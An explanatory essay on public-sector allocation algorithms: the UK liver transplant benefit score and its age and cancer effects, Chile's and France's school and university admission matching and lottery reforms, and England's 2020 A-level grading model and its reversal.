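The five-year limit contributes to this. Suppose a 30-year-old would live 30 years with a new liver and two and a half without it, while a 65-year-old would live 12 years with it and nine months without. The younger patient gains 27.5 years and the older one 11.25. If only the first five years count, the gains become 2.5 and 4.25 years, and the older patient ranks higher.

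The developers chose a five-year limit because they had no data for a longer period. A patient group objected in 2015, three years before the scheme began, that the limit would understate how much younger people stood to gain. Narayanan and colleagues note that the developers' 2024 paper discussed the limit without mentioning its effect on younger patients.

It is less clear how far a longer horizon would help the young. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares people who had a transplant with people who did not. The gain in survival was 4.93 years for those aged 18 to 29, 6.43 years for those aged 30 to 49, 6.30 years for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.67 years for those over 70. On these figures, older patients no longer have a large advantage, but the young are not far ahead. The youngest adults gain less than the middle-aged because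 they live longer without a transplant. This measure also covers a limited period, so it too misses the last decades of a young patient's life.

### Fewer deaths and longer waits

The predictions reflect a real difference, since older patients are more likely to die while they wait. Giving them more livers reduced short-term deaths on the list and evened out mortality across age groups. Allen and colleagues found that in the first two years, deaths on the list fell significantly, survival from the date of listing improved, and survival after transplant did not worsen. The scheme made the list fairer if fairness means that everyone on it should face a similar risk of dying before a liver arrives.

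Later figures are less impressive. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 percent of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the share has ranged from 6 to 12 percent, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, though the pandemic disrupted some of those years. The 2018 reform introduced the score and a national list at the same time, so comparing results before and after it cannot separate their effects. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that some of the improvement came from sending livers to high-need patients in regions that had been short of them.

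The change lengthened waits for younger patients. Those aged 26 to 39 used to wait an average of 172 days, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. By 2023 the gap had grown to 156 days, according to BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. The surgeon Nigel Heaton told the BBC that his younger patients would not die immediately but were deteriorating, which made a successful transplant less likely.

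The formula also does not account for how ill people feel, because a day spent in bed counts as much as a day at work. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a joint statement by seven patient organisations, one patient who had waited more than three years described being able to do little except nap on the sofa. The organisations asked for quality of life to count, but acknowledged that it would be hard to measure across different diseases.

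Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, had been waiting two years for a liver when she spoke to the BBC. Narayanan and colleagues, drawing on a Financial Times investigation, recount that she learned by accident that an algorithm would decide her place. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her that she would not understand. She worked out how her age affected her score from an online calculator that the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team had built. Her doctors could not override the score, and she could not appeal. A national appeals panel has existed since 2011, but it decides whether unusual cases can join the waiting list and gives them no extra priority there.

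### An error about cancer

The age effect largely follows from the goal and the five-year limit, so people can reasonably disagree about whether it is a fault. The score's treatment of cancer was more plainly a mistake. In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) simulated patients with chronic liver disease, then added a tumour and changed nothing else. The tumour raised the patients' predicted survival without a transplant. A small cancer roughly doubled it, which lowered the patient's score.

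Narayanan and colleagues trace the problem to separate models for patients with and without cancer, built on different groups of people. The cancer patients in the data may have been healthier in other respects. The absurdity appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both models, because each could look sensible on its own. In the first three years, cancer patients rarely received livers through the score, and they were 1.58 times as likely as other patients with chronic liver disease to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated.

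NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates in October 2022. In May 2023 it removed the effect of being in hospital from the models for patients without cancer. Both changes left the five-year limit in place. Changing the software also carries risks. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes accidentally introduced an untested change to the liver ranking, which for eight days altered how many patients appeared on it.

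### The 2025 review

By 2025 the health service was formally reviewing the whole scheme, with surveys of patients and staff. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors typically diagnose when patients are in their twenties or thirties. Its response to the September draft lists the main recommendations:

- a score based on need, which would include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD;
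- no use of age as an unadjusted variable;
- a tool with which patients and others could calculate a score;
- a route for patients to appeal against their priority;
- a single system for all the main groups of patients, with extra points for diagnoses that the basic score treats badly.

Switching from benefit to need would be a smaller change than it sounds, because the existing score already consists mostly of need. If the new score predicted death without a transplant and still used age, older patients would probably still rank ahead of younger ones. The recommendations on age and quality of life are therefore likely to matter more to younger patients than the change of goal. In the Edinburgh data, a score based on UKELD alone would have been equal for the typical older and younger patient. Removing older patients' advantage could lead to more deaths among older people on the list. Krishna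 Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told the BBC that any change in favour of one group would disadvantage another.

Progress since then has been mostly administrative. In November 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) reported that work on the likely impact of the recommendations was under way. Manas (2025), the organisation's medical director for transplantation, announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that its implementation would be led by Lisa Mumford and Ian Rowe, one of the doctors who had exposed the cancer error. In July 2026, however, NHS Blood and Transplant's web page *National Liver Offering Scheme* still presented the Transplant Benefit Score as the method in use. There is no public sign that the new score, an official calculator or the appeal route has started. PSC Support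 had reason to worry about delay, since some changes that NHS Blood and Transplant's advisers had agreed earlier were still not in place after more than five years.

### Children and adult hearts

The same organisation has changed its rules for hearts, which rely on a fixed order of patient groups rather than predicted benefit. Previously, when a donor was 16 or older, urgent adult patients came before urgent children. Doctors at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, asked for a review. The resulting report, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Fixed-term working group to review the allocation policy of donor hearts* (2025), found that 19 percent of children listed for an urgent transplant between 2018 and 2023 had died within a year, compared with 12 percent of adults.

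The group recommended considering a change that would give children more access to adult hearts. If teenagers received more of them, smaller hearts might become available for younger children. The group believed the law allowed the use of age if there was a clinical justification. It asked for modelling first, because some versions of the change would send hearts on longer journeys and could harm adult recipients. It advised against a quick fix that would soon need replacing, because changes to the allocation system took so long to deliver.

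On 2 December 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant announced that, from the following week, suitable adult hearts would go to urgent child patients ahead of adults. It expects the number of child heart transplants to rise by a third. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reported that urgently ill children had waited up to five times as long as urgent adults, and that the change followed pressure from doctors and families and debates in Parliament in late November. The heart campaigners had a simpler target than the liver patients did, because the published order showed that adults came first. The liver policy listed age as one of more than twenty inputs without showing how much it counted.

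## School and university places in Chile and France: objections to the lottery

Many families applying to schools want the same few. Chile and France each built a national system that collected applicants' choices, matched them to places by computer, and used a lottery to choose between applicants whom the rules ranked equally. People objected much more to the lottery than to the matching. France gave up the lottery after 2017 and had universities rank their applicants instead. Chile replaced its lottery with a formula in 2025, and its Congress has since taken up a bill that would let popular schools choose some of their pupils again.

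### How deferred acceptance works

Both systems build on *deferred acceptance*, which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described in 1962. It is the procedure in rounds from the hostel example, and it is called deferred because no place is final until the last round.

Suppose four pupils apply to three schools. North and Park have one place each, and Bridge has two. Every school puts siblings of its current pupils first and orders everyone else by a single random draw. Clara has a sister at Park, and the other three have no siblings at any of the schools.

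| Pupil | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Number in the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | North | Park | Bridge | 3 |
| Diego | North | Park | Bridge | 1 |
| Elena | Park | North | Bridge | 2 |
| Mateo | Park | Bridge | North | 4 |

1. Clara and Diego apply to North. Neither has a sibling there, so the draw decides, and North holds Diego and rejects Clara. Elena and Mateo apply to Park, which holds Elena and rejects Mateo.
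2. Clara applies to Park. Her sister gives her priority, so Park holds Clara and releases Elena. Mateo applies to Bridge, which holds him.
3. Elena applies to North, but Diego has the better number, so North rejects her.
4. Elena applies to Bridge, which still has a place. Everyone now has a school, and the provisional places become final.

Diego gets his first choice, Clara and Mateo their second, and Elena her third. If Elena had drawn number 1 and Diego number 2, she would have taken North from him in the third round and he would have ended up at Bridge. Clara would have got Park or better under any draw. The lottery only breaks ties between applicants with equal priority, so it matters a great deal when few applicants have any priority or when nearly all share the same one.

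Pupils can safely list the schools in their true order. Clara loses nothing by trying North first, because Park will compare her with the pupil it is holding however late she applies. Moving a school up her list doesn't improve her chances there either, because schools ignore where applicants rank them. In the early 1980s Lester Dubins and David Freedman, and separately Alvin Roth, proved that when applicants apply to schools, as they do here, none can get a better place by submitting a false list. The guarantee fails if the system limits the length of the list, because a pupil might then use up all her entries on schools that reject her. It also fails if schools favour applicants who put them first.

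Boston's public schools used to fill their places permanently with the pupils who had listed them first, and considered second choices only if places remained. In the example, Park would have accepted Elena permanently in the first round. Clara, rejected by North, would have found Park full despite her sister, and gone to Bridge. She could have avoided this by listing Park first, even though she preferred North. Some Boston parents understood this and met to share tactics, while families who answered honestly were put at a disadvantage. In 2005 the city switched to deferred acceptance, largely because it protected parents who did not use such tactics.

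The procedure can leave two pupils each holding the place the other would prefer, because a swap would pass over a third pupil with higher priority at one of the schools. Ruling out the swap is easier to defend if the third pupil has a sister at that school than if she only drew a better lottery number.

### Chile takes admissions away from schools

About 90 percent of Chilean pupils attend state-funded schools, according to Libertad y Desarrollo (LyD, 2026), a free-market think tank that has long criticised the admission system. These schools, many of them private, used to run their own admissions. The law already forbade them to select pupils up to sixth grade, but many still did, based on grades and family background.

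The Inclusion Law of 2015 tried to end this. As LyD's *Consideraciones y propuestas para mejorar el sistema de admisión escolar* (2025) recounts, the law required that schools "not subject admission" to selection processes and banned interviews, entrance tests and the use of applicants' academic records. It also created the School Admission System (SAE, from its Spanish initials). Families list schools on a government website, and a central computer allocates the places. The government phased the system in from 2016, starting with the Magallanes region in the far south.

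The fullest assessment so far comes from twelve education specialists whom the education ministry and the Senate convened at the end of 2024. Mesa Técnica Sistema de Admisión Escolar's *Informe de Recomendaciones* (2025), the panel's report, sets out how the system orders applicants when a school has too few places:

1. brothers and sisters of current pupils;
2. "priority pupils", meaning those from poorer households, up to 15 percent of places;
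3. children of the school's staff;
4. former pupils whom the school did not expel;
5. everyone else, by random draw.

The draw also breaks ties within each of the first four groups. After the main round, a second round runs the same procedure on the places left over. Families who need a school later in the year, for example because they have moved house, join a first-come, first-served list. In 2023, 37 percent of the pupils who entered a new school did so through this list, which does not use deferred acceptance.

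### What the system achieved

For the 2025 school year, 473,482 pupils applied. The system gave 53 percent their first choice, 70 percent one of their top three and 74 percent some school on their list. In pre-kindergarten, where there are more places, over 80 percent got their first choice. The Mesa Técnica calls these results efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Deferred acceptance does not quite guarantee that, because of the swaps it rules out. The panel's unanimous findings are more solid. It found that families can apply on equal terms, that schools cannot discriminate arbitrarily, and that outsiders can reproduce the results from public data. It concluded that the evidence did not justify replacing the system.

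The law's supporters had also hoped that it would mix children from richer and poorer families, but it has not done so to any significant degree. The panel attributes most of the remaining segregation to where families live and which schools they prefer. Citing research from 2023, UDD (2025), a survey report from the private Universidad del Desarrollo, reports that segregation increased in areas with divided neighbourhoods or many private schools, as better-off families moved to private schools outside the system.

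A matching procedure can do little about families' preferences. If poor and rich families list different schools, it will send their children to different schools. The priority for poorer pupils might have helped, but more than two-thirds of pupils in state-funded schools qualify for it, so most schools exceed the 15 percent quota anyway. In the panel's simulations, raising the quota to 50 percent increased first-choice placements among the pupils it was meant to help by only 1.7 percent, and raising it to 70 percent increased them by 4.8 percent. Most of the panel still recommended a 50 percent quota.

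Parents' opinions of the system closely follow their results. In a 2024 ministry survey that used the Chilean school scale of 1 to 7, 46 percent of parents gave the system a 6 or 7, and 22 percent gave it a failing mark. The average was close to 7 among parents whose child got their first choice, 5.4 after a second choice, 5.1 after a third, and 1.8 when the child got none of the schools on the list. Any admission method would disappoint about as many families, because popular schools have a fixed number of places. The ratings are therefore better evidence of how parents feel about losing than of whether they think a lottery is fair.

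### The case against the "tómbola"

Other polls asked about fairness directly, and the results were unfavourable to the draw, which Chileans call the *tómbola*, after a raffle drum. According to UDD, 78 percent of people considered it unfair for an excellent pupil to miss a place at an academically demanding school because of the draw. In a 2024 survey that the panel cites, 61 percent supported selection by merit at such schools and 24 percent opposed it. Both questions concerned demanding schools, so the results are weak evidence of whether people want an ordinary popular school to choose its pupils.

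Critics' most striking number comes from a ministry document. T13's *Fin de la “tómbola”* (2026) reported the ministry's estimate that the draw places 68 percent of pupils in the first year of upper secondary school, when they are about 14. The figure covers one grade, in which many pupils change schools and compete for the same places. It also includes pupils who won a place they wanted, so it shows how often chance decides, not how many pupils lose out. The ministry was preparing a bill to reduce the role of chance when the document appeared. Even so, it is hard to explain to a family that thinks grades should count why a draw settles about two in three places when pupils already have years of grades.

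LyD (2025) added that pupils in the top fifth of their previous school got their first choice less often than other applicants. Strong pupils probably apply more often to popular schools, where the odds are worse. The algorithm did not penalise good grades, because it had no data on them. The parents of strong pupils, however, complain that the system treats their children like any others, and the panel heard this often in its hearings. Earlier research had found that families of average pupils valued the equal access.

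The law did allow some selection. A demanding school with too many applicants could fill up to 30 percent of its places from pupils in the top fifth of their previous school. The number of schools using this exception fell from 36 in 2020 to four in 2024, partly because running a demanding programme for a minority of pupils is expensive.

Some objections were about siblings, distance and exceptions rather than merit. The sibling rule covers only blood relatives, so a stepbrother who lives in the same house does not count. Distance from home does not count, so a child could lose a place at the nearest school to someone from across the city. Head teachers could not create an extra place for a pupil whose family had cancelled a move, or for a second twin. Only the ministry could make exceptions, and it often answered too late. The panel proposed letting each head award a small, capped number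 of exceptional places, with written reasons, which would be a power of override in the terms used for the hostel.

### A draw without a draw

The first change came in late 2024, during negotiations over the 2025 budget law. The government of President Gabriel Boric agreed to suspend the random component for the 2026 school year and to convene the panel. 24 Horas' *Diputada Romero celebra fin de la “tómbola”* (2024) quotes a deputy, Natalia Romero, who welcomed the deal and asked for academic merit and distance from home to be considered next.

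The deal suspended the draw without replacing it with merit or distance. Most of the panel wanted Congress to repeal the suspension, because any new criteria would have to be introduced gradually, with time to explain them to families, but Congress left it in force. The ministry therefore had to order tied applicants without a lottery, while the law still barred it from using any meaningful information about them.

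Its solution was a formula that combined the applicant's national identity number with the school's official code. Academics at the University of Chile and the Catholic University developed it, according to *Educación modifica mecanismo de selección escolar para 2026*, with the stated aim of making tie-breaking transparent and traceable. Because the school's code is part of the formula, the same applicant can rank near the top at one school and near the bottom at another.

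Very little changed for families. An identity number has nothing to do with how well a child studies or how much her parents want the school, so if the formula scrambles the numbers properly, the resulting order is as arbitrary as a draw. LyD called the replacement "merely a cosmetic change", and the results support this view. Radio Nuevo Mundo (2025) reported that 52.5 percent of applicants for 2026 got their first choice, compared with 53 percent the year before.

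The one technical difference is that nobody can know the result of a draw in advance, whereas anyone with the formula and an identity number could work out a child's position before applying. Under deferred acceptance, a family would still gain nothing by misstating its preferences, though it might avoid hoping for a place its child won't get. Parents could also check the result afterwards, but outsiders could already reproduce the results under the draw. The new formula mainly let the government comply with the budget deal and let its opponents say that the *tómbola* was over.

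A more substantial bill was already in Congress. The panel had written its recommendations to guide amendments to that bill, which was awaiting detailed debate on the Senate floor in October 2025, according to an agenda from Senado (2025). Under the panel's proposals, a limited number of demanding schools could have selected up to 80 percent of their pupils by marks alone from seventh grade onward, provided that at least 40 percent were priority pupils. Other oversubscribed schools could have given priority to the top 5 percent of pupils from each previous school. The central system would have applied all these criteria itself.

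### The "mutual choice" bill

In June 2026 the new president, José Antonio Kast, sent Congress a different bill. His education minister, María Paz Arzola, had studied admissions at LyD and had been one of the panel's twelve members. The bill would create a procedure called *mutual choice*, open to any school that had more applicants than places in the previous year. As La Prensa Austral's *¿Se acaba la tómbola?* (2026) explains, a school could choose whether to use it, and would have to describe its method to the ministry beforehand. It could take into account:

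- grades, from seventh grade onwards;
- the family's commitment to the school's educational approach;
- attendance at information meetings;
- particular aptitudes, in specialised schools;
- distance from home, or the municipality where the family lives.

Schools could also interview parents. The draw would still fill places at schools that did not opt in, and any places that mutual choice left unfilled. Schools that did opt in would have to reserve 20 percent of places for priority pupils and 10 percent for pupils with disabilities or permanent special educational needs, if enough of them applied.

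A small change in the wording of the law makes much of this possible. The 2015 law forbids schools to select applicants. The version that the Chamber of Deputies approved forbids "arbitrary" selection, according to CNN Chile's summary, *Cámara aprobó reforma al Sistema de Admisión Escolar* (2026), so someone would have to decide which selection is arbitrary.

Arzola argues that the current system has failed to recognise some pupils' merit and has weakened schools that cannot choose families who share their approach. Her deputy, Daniel Rodríguez, said that the bill is based on trust in schools and would improve the system without abolishing it. UDD (2026) describes similar criticisms of the system's rigidity and reliance on chance. A real weakness of a draw is that a school with a strong musical or religious programme may receive pupils whose families chose it only because it was safe or nearby,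 while a child who cares about the programme goes elsewhere.

Opponents worry most about interviews. José Pablo Valenzuela, who directs an education research centre at the University of Chile, warned that interviews could bring subjective judgements and discrimination into admissions. Gálvez (2026) reported in *La paradoja del Mineduc* that the president's own message to Congress cited an OECD text on the dangers of letting schools select students. The ministry replied that the bill contained the necessary safeguards.

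Commitment is much harder to verify than grades, and a parent who works shifts may miss the meetings where she could have shown it. The panel was aware of this problem, and most of its members wanted schools to hold open days but did not want attendance to affect a child's chances. The 20 percent reserve for poorer pupils is also less generous than it looks. More than two-thirds of pupils in these schools qualify, so a school could fill its reserve and still have a far richer intake than the system as a whole.

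Schools selected young children before 2016 even though the law forbade it, which gives some reason to doubt the safeguards. The ministry would know more this time because it would have each school's description of its method. The government also tightened the bill in July. Dipres' *Informe Financiero Complementario* (2026), a report by the state budget office, lists amendments that route applications through a public ministry registry and forbid schools to charge for applying. The amendments also forbid schools to demand information about a family's social or economic situation, though an interviewer can learn a good deal about it without asking.

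On 5 August the Chamber approved the bill by 111 votes to 28, with one abstention (La Prensa Austral, *Cámara de Diputados aprobó la reforma al Sistema de Admisión Escolar*, 2026). The votes against came mainly from the Broad Front, the Communists and part of the Socialist Party (Cooperativa, *Cámara Baja aprobó la reforma al Sistema de Admisión Escolar*, 2026). The size of the majority suggests that the draw had few defenders outside the left.

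The Senate's education committee approved the bill in principle in October. *Reforma al Sistema de Admisión Escolar (SAE) avanza en el Congreso* (Carmona, 2026) reports that, in the text the committee considered, the central system still allocates every place, and mutual choice is a preliminary stage that checks which applicants meet a school's own criteria. El Pingüino's *Sistema de Admisión Escolar* (2026) also reports stronger guarantees for the interviews. The next step was a vote on the Senate floor. Schools cannot select under the new rules until both houses agree on a text.

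### France: from a lottery to local rankings

France had a similar dispute earlier and settled it faster. From 2009 a national website called Admission Post-Bac (APB) handled most applications to first-year higher education. Applicants ranked their choices, and a form of deferred acceptance matched them to places. Selective programmes, such as the preparatory classes for the elite *grandes écoles*, ranked applicants on their school records. Ordinary university courses could not, because the law opened them to everyone who had passed the *baccalauréat*, the school-leaving exam.

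When one of these degrees had too many applicants, APB ordered them by where they lived, how high they had placed the degree on their list, and their family situation. It then broke the remaining ties by lot. Using list position brought back the problem Boston had removed. An applicant who put a popular degree first went ahead of one who put it second, so someone who submitted an honest list could miss out on a place that a tactical list would have secured.

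Few applicants could have worked this out, since the ministry explained the procedure poorly. When an association of school pupils asked for the source code in 2016, the ministry sent it as a printout. By 2017 about 170 degrees had to allocate places by lottery, including some in sports science, psychology and law. That July, about 87,000 applicants still had no offer after the main rounds. The draw was the most visible result of the shortage of places, though not its cause. An applicant with excellent marks in the right subjects could lose a place to one who had barely passed.

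Emmanuel Macron's government, elected in spring 2017, had already promised to end the draw when the data protection regulator, the CNIL, intervened. In a formal notice published that September, the CNIL gave the ministry three months to stop deciding on applicants solely by algorithm and to inform them better. It relied on a 1978 French law with a rule similar to the GDPR's Article 22. It objected that no person took part in the decisions on ordinary degrees, but it did not condemn chance as such. In December the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, annulled the ministerial circular that had provided for the draw. By then the government was already preparing a replacement, so the legal rulings hastened and shaped a reversal that politicians wanted anyway.

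A law of March 2018 created the new platform, Parcoursup. Applicants list up to ten choices without ranking them. At each university, a committee of teaching staff ranks the applicants for each degree. Universities still cannot turn anyone away from an ordinary degree while places remain, though they can make an offer conditional on extra classes. When a degree has more applicants than places, the committee's ranking determines who gets in.

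The central algorithm now does less. It adjusts each committee's order to meet quotas for students on grants and for applicants from outside the area, then sends out offers. Applicants accept or decline, and each place that comes free goes to the next person in line. In effect, the applicants carry out the rounds of deferred acceptance themselves, over several weeks. They never submit a ranking, so they can't falsify one, but many have to wait. In the first year, about half of the roughly 800,000 applicants had no offer on the opening day.

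### Who gains discretion

The French reform formally put people back in charge, but a committee with several thousand applications and a few weeks cannot read them all closely. Many committees used a spreadsheet to combine marks into a score, with weights they chose themselves, and the ministry supplied a tool for this. Many local algorithms thus replaced a single national one. This satisfied the CNIL's demand for human involvement, although a formula still mostly determined some applicants' rank.

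The local formulas were also harder for the public to see. The ministry published the code of the central algorithm in May 2018, but the new law protected the confidentiality of the committees' deliberations. Rejected applicants could ask about the criteria and the reasons in their own case, but outsiders had no such right. The Council of State confirmed this in 2019, when a students' union sought the formulas of a university in the French Caribbean. In 2020 the national audit office found that some committees adjusted marks according to the applicant's school, which can penalise a good pupil from a weak school. It recommended publishing the local algorithms. The Constitutional Council ruled the same year that universities must publish their criteria after each admissions round and say how far they had used automated processing, though they need not publish the formula itself.

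University teachers gained discretion in France, and the heads of popular schools would gain it in Chile. All or most of the matching procedure survives in both countries. It has always required a ranking of applicants for each school or degree, and the dispute was over who should set that ranking. Under the old systems, legislatures set most of it and left the rest to chance. When legislatures let institutions set the ranking, the most popular institutions gain the most, because those with spare places don't have to choose among applicants.

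Letting schools select pupils benefits applicants with good marks and those whose parents can attend meetings and do well in interviews. A pupil with average marks loses the lottery, the one method that gave her the same chance as everyone else. If the school really applied the criteria it announced, she may get better reasons for her rejection than a draw could give her. Nobody can lobby a lottery, and one national draw is fairly easy to audit. In Chile, 7,760 schools took part in the 2026 admissions round, and under the bill the ministry could have to check a separate method for every oversubscribed school that opted in.

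## Exam grades in England in 2020: a reversal within days

English universities choose most of their students by exam results. They make offers months in advance, on condition that the applicant gets certain grades in A-levels, the exams that pupils take at about 18. In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the government closed schools to most children and cancelled the summer's exams. Ofqual, which regulates qualifications in England, had the exam boards calculate grades with a statistical model instead. Pupils received their A-level grades on 13 August, and the government dropped the model four days later.

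### Why ministers wanted a model

Teachers' judgement was the obvious substitute for exams, and Ofqual collected it. In June, schools sent the exam boards the grade they thought each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject. But ministers had already decided not to use these grades unadjusted. On 31 March the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had directed Ofqual to standardise grades across schools, so that a B would mean the same everywhere, and to keep the overall distribution close to that of earlier years.

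Teachers tend to predict too high. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the technical report it published on results day, reviews earlier research in which about half of predictions were right, a third were too high and a sixth too low. The grades that schools submitted in 2020 followed this pattern:

| Share of A-level entries | A* | A or above | B or above | C or above | E or above (a pass) |
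|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams in 2019 | 7.7% | 25.2% | 51.1% | 75.5% | 97.5% |
| Teachers' grades in 2020 | 13.9% | 37.7% | 64.9% | 87.0% | 99.7% |
| Model's grades in 2020 | 8.9% | 27.6% | 53.8% | 78.0% | 98.2% |

Between 2018 and 2019, the share of grades at A or above had changed by about one percentage point. The teachers' grades would have raised it by 12.5 points. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how each pupil would do on a "good day". That is reasonable for a single pupil, but some pupils have a bad day every year, and nobody can predict which ones. Teachers expected 0.3 percent of entries to fail, while 2.5 percent had failed in 2019.

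Ofqual worried even more about differences between schools. It had no time to train teachers to a common standard, so a pupil with a strict teacher could lose a university place to an equally good pupil with a lenient teacher. Research also suggested that teachers are better at ranking pupils than at predicting their grades. Ofqual therefore asked schools for a ranking as well.

### How the model set grades

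In larger classes, the model used the teachers' ranking and ignored their grades. For an A-level subject at one school, the steps were roughly these:

1. Teachers rank the pupils from strongest to weakest, without ties.
2. The exam board works out what share of the school's pupils got each grade or better in that subject over the previous three years.
3. It compares this year's pupils with those earlier pupils on their results in GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at 16. If this year's group did better, it moves the distribution up.
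4. It gives out the grades in that distribution from the top of the ranking to the bottom.
5. Exam boards place all the country's pupils on one scale of notional marks, and set national grade boundaries that bring the results close to the prediction for the subject.

Step 3 uses a short formula. For each grade,

P = c + r(q − p).

Here c is the share of past pupils who got that grade or better. National figures on how GCSE results relate to A-level results give two predictions, q for this year's pupils and p for the earlier ones. The weight r is the proportion of pupils with usable GCSE records, taken from whichever group has fewer. A pupil's own GCSE results affected her grade only by helping to shift the distribution for the whole class.

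Suppose a school has a class of twenty, and sixty pupils took the subject there in the previous three years. If the GCSE results of the two groups are equally good, the class gets these grades:

| | A* | A | B | C | D | E | U (fail) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past pupils | 3 | 9 | 15 | 18 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Share with this grade or better | 5% | 20% | 45% | 75% | 90% | 96.7% | 100% |
| This year's class | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

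Leah is a steady pupil whose teacher gave her a D but ranked her last in a class of twenty. Since 96.7 percent of twenty is 19.3, the model rounds down and passes only nineteen pupils. Leah fails because two of the sixty pupils in earlier years, whom she may never have met, failed. If only one had failed, the figure would have been 19.7, and the whole class would have passed.

Better GCSE results in this class might not be enough for Leah to pass. Suppose they raise the predicted pass rate by half a percentage point, from 96.5 percent for the earlier pupils to 97 percent for this class, and r is 0.9. P is then about 97.1 percent, or 19.4 pupils, and Leah still fails. If the rise were a full point, she would just pass. The national boundaries in step 5 could also give her a pass, but only if they moved a long way. In the original case her notional mark is 75, and an E starts at 100. In the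 example in Ofqual's report, a class of 35, the pupil ranked last also provisionally fails.

The same arithmetic limited the best pupils' grades. If only one of the sixty had achieved an A*, the predicted share would be 1.7 percent, or a third of a pupil in a class of twenty, so the pupil ranked first would provisionally get an A, however good she was.

### Small classes and private schools

A school's past results are a poor guide when only a few pupils take a subject, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades in small classes. It measured size with an average of the number of pupils this year, n, and the number in the earlier years, m:

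H = 2 / (1/n + 1/m).

If H was below 5, the teachers' grades determined the distribution. If it was above 15, the model alone determined it. Between those limits, Ofqual combined the two. Leah's class has an H of 30, so her teacher's D does not count. A class of four with twelve predecessors has an H of 6, which gives the teachers' grades 90 percent of the weight.

Relying fully on teachers' grades where a school had few entries was statistically sensible, but it exempted some pupils from a correction that lowered most other pupils' grades. In Latin, 72 percent of schools had entries small enough for this rule to apply, compared with 9 percent in mathematics. Among pupils with GCSE records, the share of Latin grades at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the national prediction. In mathematics the difference was 0.4 points. Ofqual had expected some inflation of this kind and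 could have offset it by grading larger classes more harshly, but decided that this would be unfair to the pupils in them.

Schools with small classes benefited most, and many of those are private. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose at every type of school, but by very different amounts:

| Type of school | 2019 | 2020, model | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (private) | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
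| Comprehensive | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academy | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education college | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Ofqual pointed out that such changes vary between types of school in any year, but none of these groups' results had changed by more than two points the year before. Colleges often teach large classes, so their pupils were much less likely to keep a generous grade from a teacher.

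The process lowered 39.1 percent of the teachers' A-level grades, or about 281,000, left 58.7 percent unchanged and raised 2.2 percent. Most of the reductions were by one grade, and only 3.5 percent of grades fell by two or more, as Leah's did. Ofqual stressed that 96.4 percent of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's, but a pupil whose university offer required three As could still lose her place over a single B.

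### What the accuracy tests measured

Because nobody had taken the 2020 exams, Ofqual tested eleven versions of the model on 2019, using data from earlier years to predict results it already knew. At A-level, the version it chose predicted exactly the right grade for 68 percent of entries in history, 61 percent in mathematics, 50 percent in French and 27 percent in Italian. Among schools with at least ten entries, its predictions were within one grade for over 90 percent of pupils in 51 of 55 subjects.

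These results overstate the model's accuracy. Ofqual had no teacher rankings for 2019, so it ranked pupils by their actual exam marks, a ranking no teacher in 2020 could have supplied. Ofqual acknowledged that its accuracy figures assumed the schools' rankings were correct. The tests therefore show how well the model could predict a school's distribution of grades, but not how many pupils in 2020 would get the grade they deserved. However, the tests also left out the special treatment of small classes, and this omission may have made the model look less accurate in subjects such as Italian.

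The version Ofqual chose was not quite the most accurate either. In each of the four A-levels it used to compare versions, at least one other version was more accurate, by between 0.7 and 2.2 percentage points. Ofqual preferred its choice partly because four exam boards could apply it consistently and schools could understand it. Ofqual also found that this version's errors were less related to the make-up of a school's intake than the closest alternative's were.

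Ofqual defended the accuracy figures by comparing them with ordinary marking, in which two examiners can give the same work different grades, and the ranges were similar. But an examiner's error can affect any pupil, while the model was most likely to be wrong about pupils who differed from those their school had taught before. These included unusually strong pupils at schools with weak results, to whom a national exam is supposed to give a chance.

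### From Scotland's reversal to England's

Scotland, which has its own exam system, published its results on 4 August. Its exam authority had lowered about 125,000 of the teachers' grades, roughly a quarter. This cut the pass rate for Highers, the main exams for university entrance, by about 15 percentage points in the poorest areas and 7 in the richest. Pupils protested, and opposition parties prepared a vote of no confidence in the education secretary, John Swinney. On 11 August he restored the teachers' grades.

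England's A-level results were due two days later. Late that evening, Williamson promised that pupils could appeal for their mock exam grade if it was higher, but he kept the model. Mock exams are practice papers that schools set during the year. After results day, pupils demonstrated in Westminster, some chanting "fuck the algorithm". Labour, head teachers and a growing number of the government's own MPs called for teachers' grades to be used instead, and campaigners prepared court cases on pupils' behalf. GCSE results, with nearly 4.8 million more entries, were due on 20 August.

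Williamson and Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, reversed the policy on 17 August. Wales and Northern Ireland abandoned their calculated A-level grades the same day. Pupils in England received the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). The reversal was easier because no pupil's grade went down. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, later blamed a "mutant algorithm", although the model had largely done what Williamson had asked for. Several local councils dropped their own scoring systems around the same time.

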